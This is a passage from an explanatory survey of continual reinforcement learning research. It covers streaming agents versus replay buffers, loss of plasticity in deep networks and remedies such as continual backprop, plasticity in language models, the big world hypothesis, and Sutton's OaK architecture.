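The revision has stronger evidence on changing conditions. A simulated four-legged robot learned to move on a floor that switched between high and very low friction every two million steps. The streaming agent kept recovering and improving on repeated visits to each floor. SAC didn't match this with any of seven buffer sizes, from one record to a million. A small buffer helped only in part, so outdated records from the other floor are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

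Elsayed and colleagues also ran a streaming agent on a microcontroller board smaller than a matchbox, with 512 kilobytes of on-chip memory. The agent learned Pong from a small greyscale picture, using a network of 4,539 weights. Everything it kept from one step to the next fitted into about 70 kilobytes. Storing a million pictures of that size would have taken about a gigabyte.

### From limiting updates to choosing their effect

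The drawback of the 2024 limit is that it caps the combined movement of all the weights, so each weight's share shrinks as the network grows. With a million equally active weights and κ = 2, none could move by more than half a millionth per step. In their revision, Elsayed and colleagues limit each weight separately. They divide a weight's proposed change by the largest recent change proposed for that weight, so it can never move by more than the step size, however many other weights there are.

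Sutton worked on a different solution with Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*. The designer specifies what share η of the error an update should remove, and the learner works out the step size that should achieve it. Without traces the rule is

α = η / ‖∇V(S)‖²

In the hall both inputs are 1, so the denominator is 1² + 1² = 2. To remove a fifth of the error, the robot needs a step size of 0.2/2 = 0.1, which moves its estimate from −10 to −9.2. If both inputs were ten times larger, the step size would be a hundred times smaller and the estimate would move by the same amount. For deep networks the calculation is only approximate, and traces complicate it. Sharifnassab and colleagues found that their methods often performed as well as those that use batches or replay. In 2024 Javed had taken a different approach with SwiftTD,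 a streaming method that learns a step size for each weight.

Changing step sizes cause a subtle problem with traces, which Elelimy and White worked out in November 2026. A new error is also used to correct predictions from several steps ago. If a weight's step size has changed since then, the usual formula still applies the current step size to those old predictions. They proved that each prediction's step size has to enter the trace when the prediction is made, and that Adam, the most common optimizer, can't meet this condition. The optimizer they designed to meet it beat the 2024 methods on every game in MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari. On simulated bodies it matched those methods, and in most cases it did at least as well as PPO.

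Other researchers have given streaming agents a memory for things they can no longer observe, such as a sign a robot passed two corridors ago. In *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026), such an agent was competitive with PPO on five memory tasks and on simulated bodies with some information hidden.

### What replay still does better

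Streaming agents tend to need more experience. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) call them "notoriously sample-inefficient" and attribute this to how little a network learns from reward alone when it sees each image only once. They had the agent also predict its own future internal features, so that it would learn more from each frame. This beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games and narrowed the gap with replay. The need for experience matters most on real robots, where every fall takes time and may break something. Streaming agents have learned from scratch to reach with a robot arm and to navigate with a Roomba, but walking on four legs and handling objects are still harder and less efficient for them to learn, according to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026).

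Replay also protects old knowledge. In his 2025 talk, Carmack proposed a test in which an agent cycles through eight games three times and is scored on the last cycle. He asked whether a giant replay buffer might be enough to pass it, and said that using terabytes of storage isn't crazy. That is reasonable at current disk sizes, at least for a single robot. He also warned that if an agent learns too much from stored data, its values can drift into "a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

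Supporters of both streaming and replay appeal to animals. Elsayed and colleagues present streaming as the way natural intelligence learns, moment by moment. But in 1994 the neuroscientists Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the rat explored. A year later James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that such replay lets the brain mix new memories with old ones and so avoid overwriting what it knows. The DQN researchers called their replay biologically inspired.

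Elelimy and White object that animals store an imperfect encoding of what they have understood, not raw images or sound waves. This objection applies to a buffer of a million camera frames, but not to reviewing the past in compressed form. The Alberta Plan also allows this, since an agent that plans with a world model can review a trip without having stored any pictures of it. Elsayed and colleagues called learning such a model from the stream a promising next step, but left it to future work.

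## 2024: experiments showing that networks lose the ability to learn

An agent that learns from a stream of data for years has to stay able to learn, but standard neural networks lose that ability. The fullest evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and four colleagues in Edmonton, including Sutton, published in *Nature* in August 2024. They trained networks on long series of tasks and checked whether the networks learned the late tasks as well as the early ones.

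Psychologists had already found the effect in small networks around 2000, while studying why the age at which a person learns a word matters. Tests with modern networks were less conclusive, and one covered only ten tasks, partly because of the amount of computing required. Dohare and colleagues estimated that a convincing demonstration takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as training a single network.

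### Two tests with pictures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The team used 1,000 classes of 700 pictures each to create a long series of small tasks. In each task the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses in one and stop signs from school buses in the next. For each pair, the team trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. Late pairs are no harder than early ones, so falling accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

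Networks classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly on the early pairs. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. A network with a single layer of weights scores about the same as that later result, so by then the extra layers had almost stopped helping. No step size prevented the decline. The largest step size shown did best on the first two pairs but ended below the single-layer network, while accuracy with smaller ones improved for a while and then fell.

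The test gives the network one unrealistic advantage. The team reset the weights leading to the two output units at each new pair, which a robot could do only if it were told that its task had changed. The team followed standard practice in using these resets here, but did not use them in its other experiments.

The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The network began with five classes and received five more at each later stage until it had all 100, always training on every class so far. Because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than five, accuracy would drop even in a network that still learned well, so the team compared the network at every stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. The two started out equal, and the older network was then more accurate up to about 40 classes because its earlier training helped. After that it fell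 behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5 percent lower. With continual backprop, the team's remedy, the gap disappeared, and the network reached 76.13 percent accuracy on all 100 classes.

### The ant on a changing floor

The third main experiment used reinforcement learning. A simulated ant with eight joints earned reward mainly for moving forward and lost some for violent movements and hard impacts. Every 2 million time steps, the friction of the floor changed to a random level, and the ant had to adjust its walk. The published curves run to about 20 million steps, or roughly ten friction levels.

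Dohare and colleagues trained the ant with PPO, the batch method from the streaming comparisons, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They published the rewards only as curves, on a scale marked up to 4,000 per episode (an attempt of at most 1,000 steps). The ant did well on the first floor, then did worse on each new one. PPO with specially tuned settings lasted longer, but it also declined after the first two changes. When they added continual backprop and mild L2 regularization, which keeps weights small, the reward dropped at each change of floor and then recovered.

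Even when the floor never changed, the ant trained with standard PPO improved for only about 3 million steps. Its performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop these experiments at 3 million steps, about when the collapse began. An agent's experience changes whenever its behaviour does, so it has new things to learn even when its environment stays the same.

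*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar failure in agents that cycle through a series of Atari games. Carmack's proposed test with eight games is therefore partly a test of plasticity.

### What changes inside the network

A network starting its 2,000th task differs from a fresh one only in its weights. Something about the fresh network's small random weights must therefore make learning easy, and training must destroy it. To find it, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that needed less computation. They took 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, rearranged the pixels of every picture in the same random way, and trained the network to recognize the digits. They then repeated this with new rearrangements, up to 800 times.

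Two of the three changes found in the networks were dying units and growing weights. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units output zero for every picture in a sample of 2,000 by the end. Large weights tend to make the error very sensitive to some changes in the weights and barely affected by others, so a step small enough to be safe in one direction makes hardly any progress in another.

The third change was a loss of variety among the features. If four units all respond to doorways in nearly the same way, the robot has one feature in four copies. To measure this, the team separated a layer's responses to many pictures into independent patterns and calculated what share p of the total strength belongs to each. The effective rank of the layer is then

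exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

If four patterns each have a quarter of the strength, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, it is about 1.2. A layer with an effective rank that low may be enough for the task the network has just learned, but it provides little that the network can use to learn the next one.

These three changes accompany the loss of plasticity, but the evidence that they cause it is incomplete. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, made the loss of plasticity worse than ordinary backprop did, yet none of the three measures was worse. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, cite work showing that for any such measure, someone can build an experiment in which it gives the wrong indication of plasticity. Dohare said "We are unsure about the root causes"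 in Scienceline's *AI can’t learn forever* (2025).

### Continual backprop, step by step

Ordinary backprop sets small random weights only at the start, then follows the gradient. Continual backprop also gives a few units new random weights as the network learns, choosing the units that contribute least. This is an example of generate and test, the approach the Alberta Plan had suggested for finding features.

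After each ordinary gradient step, the algorithm adds one to the age of every unit and updates its utility score:

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, which carry that output to the next layer. A unit scores high if it sends strong signals to the next layer. The score is a running average, and with η = 0.99, the setting in all the experiments, the latest step counts for 1 percent.

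Suppose a unit in one layer of the robot's network responds to doorways. It outputs 2, and its outgoing weights are 0.5 and −1.5, so its contribution on this step is 2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 4. Another unit outputs 0.1, with outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.1, and contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the second unit's utility was 0.06 before, it is now 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0598.

The replacement rate determines how often a unit is replaced. If a layer has 500 units old enough to replace and the rate is 0.0001, each step adds 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 to a counter, and one unit is replaced about every 20 steps. In the CIFAR-100 test, the rate was ten times lower, so a layer of 512 units had one replaced about every 200 steps.

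When it is time to replace a unit, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest utility, here 0.0598. It replaces the unit's incoming weights, say 3.1 and −2.4, with small random ones, say 0.2 and −0.1, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. The next layer loses only the old unit's small signals, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.1 × −0.1 = −0.01. The new unit may output 0.8, but because its outgoing weights are zero, it doesn't yet affect the rest of the network.

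It gains influence through ordinary gradient descent. If one of the units it feeds has an error of 1 and the step size is 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Once that weight is no longer zero, errors can also travel back through it and adjust the unit's incoming weights.

A new unit starts with the lowest possible utility, so the algorithm would immediately replace it if it were not protected. Each new unit is therefore exempt from replacement for a set number of updates, which was 100 in the ImageNet test, 1,000 in the CIFAR-100 test and 10,000 in the ant test.

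On the 5,000th ImageNet pair, a network with continual backprop was more accurate than it had been on the first. It also learned faster than a new network, reaching its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images instead of about 125. So the old units were still useful, and the algorithm had kept enough of them.

Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the utility score is a rule of thumb. It measures a unit's effect only on the next layer, not on the network's final answer. It also gives a high score to a unit that outputs 5 whatever the robot sees, even though that unit carries no information. The 2023 version avoided this by first subtracting the unit's average output.

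### Rival remedies

The simplest alternative is L2 regularization, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. Shrink and perturb does the same and adds a small random change to every weight. ReDo resets units whose activity is low compared with the rest of their layer. The table shows the 2024 study's results.

| Remedy | Pictures and digits | Simulated walking bodies |
|---|---|---|
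| L2 regularization | Kept improving over 5,000 ImageNet pairs, but only slowed the decline on digits | Prevented decline only when strong, which held the agent back from better ways of walking |
| Shrink and perturb | Did well on ImageNet, removed nearly all the loss on digits and part of it on CIFAR-100 | No marked gain over L2 |
| Online normalization | Better than plain backprop on digits at first, worse later | Not tested |
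| ReDo, with L2 | Not tested | Better than standard PPO, worse than L2 alone |
| Continual backprop | No decline in any test | Little or no decline, when combined with mild L2 |

Continual backprop performed best, but its inventors ran the comparison, and they call their comparison with ReDo preliminary. In the simulated ant experiment, continual backprop also needed L2 regularization. Without it, the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

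Farias and Jozefiak obtained a different ranking with their own method, self-normalized resets. They object that continual backprop replaces units at a fixed rate, whether or not any have died. Their method compares each unit's current inactivity with its past activity. If a doorway unit normally responds to every third image, it is probably dead after 200 images without a response, but a gap that long is normal for a unit that responds once in a thousand. They reported that their method outperformed competing methods, including continual backprop, on several image problems and one with scrambled text. They also proved that, for a single unit facing the worst possible sequence of targets, gradient descent can keep failing even with L2, while ideal resets bring the unit's average excess error towards zero. Each team tuned its own method, so the results are better evidence for resetting units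 in general than for either way of choosing which units to reset.

Normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, is harder to judge. Dohare and colleagues found that one version made things worse in the long run. They did not test layer normalization, which is common in language models and rescales each layer's signals separately for every example. Farias and Jozefiak report that layer normalization has helped to varying degrees in other studies.

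Resetting the whole network restores its ability to learn but erases everything it has learned. An agent with a large replay buffer can then retrain the network on its stored experience, but a streaming agent would have to start again from nothing. In the slides *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare call replay buffers an acknowledgement that deep learning doesn't work for continual learning.

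### What the experiments measured about old knowledge

Nearly all of this concerns learning new things. The ImageNet test rarely repeats a pair, and its scores come from the pair the network has just trained on. In the CIFAR-100 test, the team kept the old classes in the training data so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. They found that accuracy on a class didn't depend on when they had added it. But the network was still training on every class, so this can't show whether it would retain a class that was no longer in the training data.

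In the experiment with the unchanging floor, the ant learned to walk well and then no longer could, so it had forgotten something. It also failed to relearn what it had forgotten, so it had lost plasticity too. Dohare and colleagues blame both for the decline and did not measure them separately.

Dohare and colleagues also state that continual backprop in its current form doesn't address forgetting, because the utility score is based only on current data. It could even make forgetting worse. Suppose one unit in the robot's network responds only to the poster at home, and the robot moves to a building without posters. The unit then outputs zero, so gradient descent doesn't change its weights, and the knowledge would still be there when the robot returned. Under continual backprop, the unit's utility shrinks by 1 percent a step. At five decisions a second, 1,000 steps take a little over three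 minutes. By then less than a ten-thousandth of the utility remains, and the algorithm may soon replace the unit. Dohare and colleagues suggest a score with a longer memory but haven't tested one. Sutton's later claim that forgetting is "totally curable" therefore needs other evidence.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

The Nature study tested no language models, because training a large one even once costs millions of dollars. There are reasons to expect that language models lose less of their ability to learn. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers already train these models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage badly damaged learning in the next. Large models also use layer normalization and weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularization. But a handful of stages is a mild test. The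 ability to learn declines over many tasks, so Dohare and colleagues expected continual backprop to bring little benefit when there are only a few.

Hernandez-Garcia has since run a longer test at the company Zyphra, reported in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The team used eight GPT-type models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting their vocabulary tables. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then as much Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and repeated the sequence with fresh text for up to 48 rounds. After every round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

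Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The two smallest declined right after the first round, and the 83-million-parameter model declined after the seventh. All of them used layer normalization and the usual amount of weight decay, so those two remedies were not enough to prevent the decline.

From these results the team derived a formula for the onset:

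T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks after which learning begins to slow measurably, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size increases T by about 77 percent. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a trillion parameters, the size Oak Lab is aiming for, it gives more than 500 trillion tokens, but the formula is based on models less than a thousandth of that size. The language models learned Vietnamese only slightly more slowly, a much milder loss than that of the ant that couldn't walk.

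Some researchers suspect that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate the problem, but two results suggest that they don't fully explain it. In the Nature study, very small networks lost plasticity on a problem that changed gradually, one input at a time. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages together from the start, the three models they tried still got worse at learning Vietnamese. It took 475 billion tokens before the largest model, with 27 million parameters, learned more slowly than it had at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

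Larger models have shown a related problem after ordinary training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took versions of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens then did 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before fine-tuning. They found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, which puts the onset for 7 billion parameters at about 9 trillion tokens. But Springer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to forgetting, because a change of a given size destroys more of a model's earlier knowledge the longer the model has been trained.

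More weight decay may help. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it during the first phase of training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. On reasoning tasks, models learned best in later training when the first phase had used a setting of 1.0, or 0.3 if that phase was long, rather than the usual 0.1. In some cases this was true even though the heavier decay had made the models worse at predicting text. However, they tested only one further round of training, and an agent that never stops learning would go through endless rounds.

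Continual backprop has not yet been shown to work at this scale. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list it as a possible remedy but report no test of it. Clare Lyle, who studies plasticity at Google DeepMind, told Scienceline that "the jury's still out" on whether the method will scale, and that it might make larger models unstable on harder tasks.

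## 2024: the argument that the world is too big to learn in advance

Whether a network can keep learning for years matters only if it needs to. A large enough model might learn everything it will ever need before release, and then freezing its weights would cost nothing. Javed and Sutton argued against this in a short 2024 paper, *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. The idea had been around in Alberta for five or ten years, Sutton told Sequoia Capital. Their argument runs as follows:

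1. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents.
2. An agent therefore can't store the best response to every situation. It has to approximate, often severely.
3. At any time the agent is in one small part of the world, and the best approximation for that part differs from the best one for the rest.
4. So the agent should keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in.

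In the interview, Sutton stated the first premise without exceptions. In a March 2023 talk, Javed had claimed only that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data (Amii, 2023). Javed's version is easier to defend because whether the world is too big for an agent depends on the task. A thermostat, for example, is in the same world as a robot but needs only one fixed rule.

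### Tracking with a single number

Researchers call this constant adjustment "tracking." Suppose the robot can store only one number, its forecast of how many minutes the trip to the charger will take. It alternates between two buildings, making 100 trips in each before switching. Every trip takes 6 minutes in the first building and 20 in the second. With a fixed forecast of 13, the robot is wrong by 7 minutes every time, and no other fixed forecast has a smaller average error.

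Now suppose the robot moves its forecast halfway towards the actual time after each trip (a step size of 0.5). On its first trip in the second building it forecasts 6 minutes and is wrong by 14. The next errors are 7, 3.5 and 1.75 minutes, and by the eleventh trip the error is less than a second. The average error over the 100 trips is about 0.28 minutes, or 17 seconds. Although neither building changes, the robot has to keep learning because it can store only one forecast and the buildings have different trip times.

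The advantage would disappear if the robot had a second weight, on the poster that only the first building has. The robot would then make no error even on the first trip after a move.

Tracking also fails if the robot changes buildings after every trip. Its forecast then always lags behind, and the error settles at 9.3 minutes, compared with 7 for the fixed forecast. At this step size, tracking is more accurate only if the robot makes at least four trips before each move. Tracking therefore helps when the agent is too small to represent every situation and each situation lasts for a while.

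### Experiments with colours and Go

Sutton, Koop and Silver showed the effect in 2007 in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, using two problems in which the world itself stays the same. Koop's 2008 master's thesis under Sutton, *Investigating Experience*, describes the experiments in detail.

In the simpler problem, an agent wanders at random among 20 places, ten black ones in one block and ten white ones in another. On some steps it looks at the colour instead of moving, and it has to forecast the probability of black. It can adjust only one number. Koop scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared, so lower scores are better. The best fixed forecast, 50 percent, scores 0.69.

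When the agent looked on 80 percent of its steps, tracking reduced the average score to 0.10, about what an agent would score if it always gave the right colour a probability of 90 percent. The tracking score rose to 0.24 when the agent looked on half its steps and to 0.45 when it looked on a fifth, because it was more likely to have crossed a border between looks. Very large step sizes did worse than the fixed forecast.

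The second problem was Go on a five-by-five board. Two programs judged positions by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. One learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then stopped learning. The other started every game with new random weights. Before each move, it learned from 10,000 simulated games played from the current position, which usually gave it less training overall. It still won most of the 200 games in each comparison. The centre is usually a good place to play, so the program with fixed weights would play there even when only a corner move could save its stones.

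Tracking can make an agent forget what it learned earlier, which Koop acknowledges and calls forgetting through interference. The robot with one number forgets the first building each time it adapts to the second. David Silver tried a compromise in a later version of the Go program, which had long-term weights learned from 100,000 earlier games and short-term weights learned during the current game. Against the established program GnuGo at its weakest setting, it won 5 percent of games with the long-term weights alone, 18 percent with the short-term weights alone and 32 percent with both.

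### Can a model become big enough?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a general case for the first two premises. An agent inside its environment must be smaller than the environment, so it can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it. But size alone doesn't rule out such a model, because a large world may be repetitive. One repeat of a wallpaper pattern, for example, is enough to describe the wallpaper in a whole house.

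But a world can follow a simple rule and still be too big to predict. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) used a row of cells that follows Rule 110, in which each cell switches on or off depending on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rule is a table with eight entries, but the agent sees only some of the cells, and the hidden ones influence those it sees. As Kumar and colleagues tried deeper networks, the error kept falling without levelling off.

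They propose this pattern as a test for a big world. Let c be the agent's capacity, meaning how much information about the past it can hold, and L(c) the lowest error an agent of that capacity can achieve. In a big world the error falls as a power of capacity:

L(c) ∝ 1/cᵏ

With k = 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. In a small world, extra capacity soon stops helping because there is little left to learn. Kumar and colleagues took the idea from language models, whose errors fall in a similar way as developers add computing power. By this test, the text that language models learn from looks like a big world. That supports the first premise, but it also gives developers a reason to build a larger model instead of one that keeps learning.

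Bigger models do weaken the argument for any task that stays the same, just as the second weight did for the robot, but other tasks grow along with the agent. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent with more computing power can also sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to learn. The world also becomes harder to learn as the other agents in it get faster computers.

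The Go experiment offers limited evidence that tracking remains useful as programs get more features. The tracking program won 62.5 percent of games when both programs used 75 features, and 86.5 percent when they used 178,518. Koop found this slightly surprising, since limited memory was supposed to be the reason for tracking. But even the larger set couldn't distinguish every position, so the result doesn't show whether tracking would still help a network that could.

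The second premise implies that habits that look like mistakes can be optimal, as Leung showed for economics in *Learning in a Small/Big World*. For someone with limited memory, habits such as ignoring correlations are never optimal in a small world but can be in a big one. Forgetting can be sensible for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues count only the loss of information that would have helped with future predictions, so by their measure a robot loses nothing by forgetting a building it will never return to.

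### When an agent could stop learning

Kumar and colleagues also describe a case in which the third premise fails. If everything in the agent's past is equally informative about its future, new information is no more useful than the old information the agent would have to drop to make room, so the agent can ignore the new information and do just as well. A robot placed in a randomly chosen building for every trip would be in this position. Kumar and colleagues say that such environments don't reflect reality. That is plausible for a robot, which will usually be in the same room a second from now, but less obvious for a program that answers unrelated questions from thousands of strangers.

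Even where tracking helps, it requires only a memory that changes, which doesn't have to be in the weights. In Koop's colour problem, a fixed program could store the most recent colour and give it a high probability. A language model with frozen weights can do something similar with its context.

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied this mathematically in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to infer the relation between inputs and answers from examples in its context while that relation drifted. It made smaller errors when it had gates to control how much each past example counted. The gated version had learned during training to favour recent examples, and it followed the drift without any change to its weights. A model with frozen weights can therefore track a changing relation, at least when the drift resembles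 the drift in its training data.

Context may not be enough for learning new skills. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tests a method that improves reasoning models by revising text in their context and changing their weights. On one set of mathematics problems, almost all the improvement came from changing the weights. The text still helped, because learning from written feedback reduced how much the weights had to change, and this helped the models stay able to learn later tasks. A long context is therefore a partial substitute for continual learning. Its length is also limited, so an agent that runs for years has to decide what to leave out.

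### What the formal definitions prove

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. The paper makes "stop" precise by choosing a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. An agent has stopped learning once it settles on one of these behaviours for good.

In their example, an agent moves around a grid with ten hidden versions, each with its own walls and rewards. On each step, the version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing. No fixed policy is best in all ten, so the best agents keep switching policies. An agent that learned with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero.

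Whether a frozen language model counts as a continual learner depends on which behaviours the basis contains. The model may qualify if the basis contains only behaviours that ignore the past, because it can keep reacting to its context without ever settling on one of them. It doesn't qualify if the basis contains everything the network can do at each setting of its weights, including its reactions to context, because it settled on one of those behaviours when its developers froze it. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because designers work with a particular network and learning method. Even so, the definition leaves open whether learning has to happen in the weights.

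The argument changes what researchers should aim for. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual search for an optimal policy works against agents that learn continually. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes maximizing average reward over an endless life within a fixed computing budget. In that setting, the agent typically never reaches the best possible performance.

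Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to show that an agent of any size faces a big world. They treat the agent as part of a world like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce. They then give it a goal they call interactivity:

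interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces them given the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict what it will do. To score high, the agent has to behave in complicated ways that its past makes predictable.

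No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. Their agent has a predictor that keeps learning and a frozen copy of that predictor, and it tries to make the copy's errors exceed the learning predictor's errors by as much as possible. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the goal, because a predictor that has stopped learning is identical to its frozen copy, so the difference between their errors is zero. The proof doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is to reach a charger. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, but don't prove, that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other goals.

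Their experiment is more useful as a test of learning methods. The agent observed only its own actions and had to keep inventing new patterns that it could learn to predict. A standard deep network could not keep doing this, but a deep network whose units only add up weighted inputs, with no cut-off at zero, could, and it did better with more layers.

### The dispute over synthetic data and simulators

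If the world is too big for an agent to learn in advance, it is also too big for people to write down as training material. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, asked whether AI companies could use synthetic data, which is generated by programs, to get past the limits of internet text. Sutton called that "a big mistake". He argued that a program that generates data is small, so the world it produces is also small, and wrong. He couldn't learn from it what the investors in front of him were thinking or how a particular robot's motors would wear.

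Javed raised a different objection, that people have to decide what good synthetic data is. Huang suggested judging the data by whether it reduced a model's error. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, experts would first have to work out what data it needed, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

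Huang's suggestion deserved a better answer, because an automatic score can choose between two sets of data without an expert, although somebody still has to pick a test that matches the real task. Javed's question about the engineers also matters less as AI systems become able to write and check such data themselves. Sutton's objection that no small program contains the missing facts applies no matter who writes the program.

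Huang then brought up self-driving cars. As she understood it, many of the newest companies trained their systems mainly in simulation, adjusted them for real roads and got good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, and he was sure they had repeatedly found and fixed unacceptable differences from real driving. He asked why the agent couldn't make those fixes itself. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen on the road.

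Javed concedes in his reply that simulation can work when a company can afford the engineers. He also thinks agents should learn from simulators, provided the agents build the simulators from their own experience and can correct them as they go. Such a simulator would still be an approximation, so Sutton's complaint that synthetic worlds are wrong also applies to it. The remaining dispute is over who corrects the errors and how quickly. Simulators of Go and formal mathematics have no such errors because the program knows the rules exactly, and Koop's tracking program learned from simulated games alone.

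Developers have also begun to use learned simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models that serve as world models for agents, which could reduce the manual work Javed objects to. But if such a model's weights are frozen, someone still has to update it when the world changes.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), the idea that different neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in ever better simulated worlds could learn the process that generates reality, and should then work in the real world without further learning. If the world is too big for that, the agent will have to keep choosing what to remember and forget.

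Keen's experiments of 2025 and 2026 support Sutton and Javed on this point, though on a small scale. Engineers could add the delay that hurt Carmack's Atari agents to their simulator, but only after noticing it, as with the repairs Javed described. The frozen policies did worse on Keen's second robot even though it had the same design as the first. Most simulators match a real robot less closely than that, so a policy trained in simulation should decline at least as much. But Keen's agents had practised on only one robot. Engineers often vary friction and delays at random in simulation so that a policy learns to cope with a range of machines, and such training might have prevented some of the decline.

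## 2025: the OaK architecture

An agent that is too small to store the whole world has to decide what to learn about. Sutton's proposal is OaK (Options and Knowledge), which he had placed at step 11 of the Alberta Plan. He presented it in August 2025 at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton and in December at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features: every component of the agent learns continually, every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns, and the agent never stops creating abstractions, both of situations and of stretches of time.

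OaK keeps the policies, value functions, perception and world model of the Alberta Plan's basic agent, and adds problems that the agent sets for itself. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described what the baby was trying to find out, such as whether it could make a sound happen again (The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026)). He argued that no designer could build in all such problems, so the agent has to invent them. The "knowledge" in the name is what the agent predicts will happen when it follows one of its options.

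### Options and their models

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option by three things:

- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation
- an initiation set I, the situations in which the agent may start the option

One of their examples is a mobile robot docking with its battery charger. The robot can start this option only in states where it can see the charger, which form the initiation set. The policy then steers it, and the option ends (β = 1) once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. OaK drops the initiation set, so an option consists of a policy and a stopping rule.

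After each action, the agent stops with probability β or else picks its next action from the same policy. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step. The agent can therefore use the same method to choose between turning left and driving to the doorway.

An option model predicts what the whole option will lead to. It has two parts:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(K = k, Sₖ = s′)

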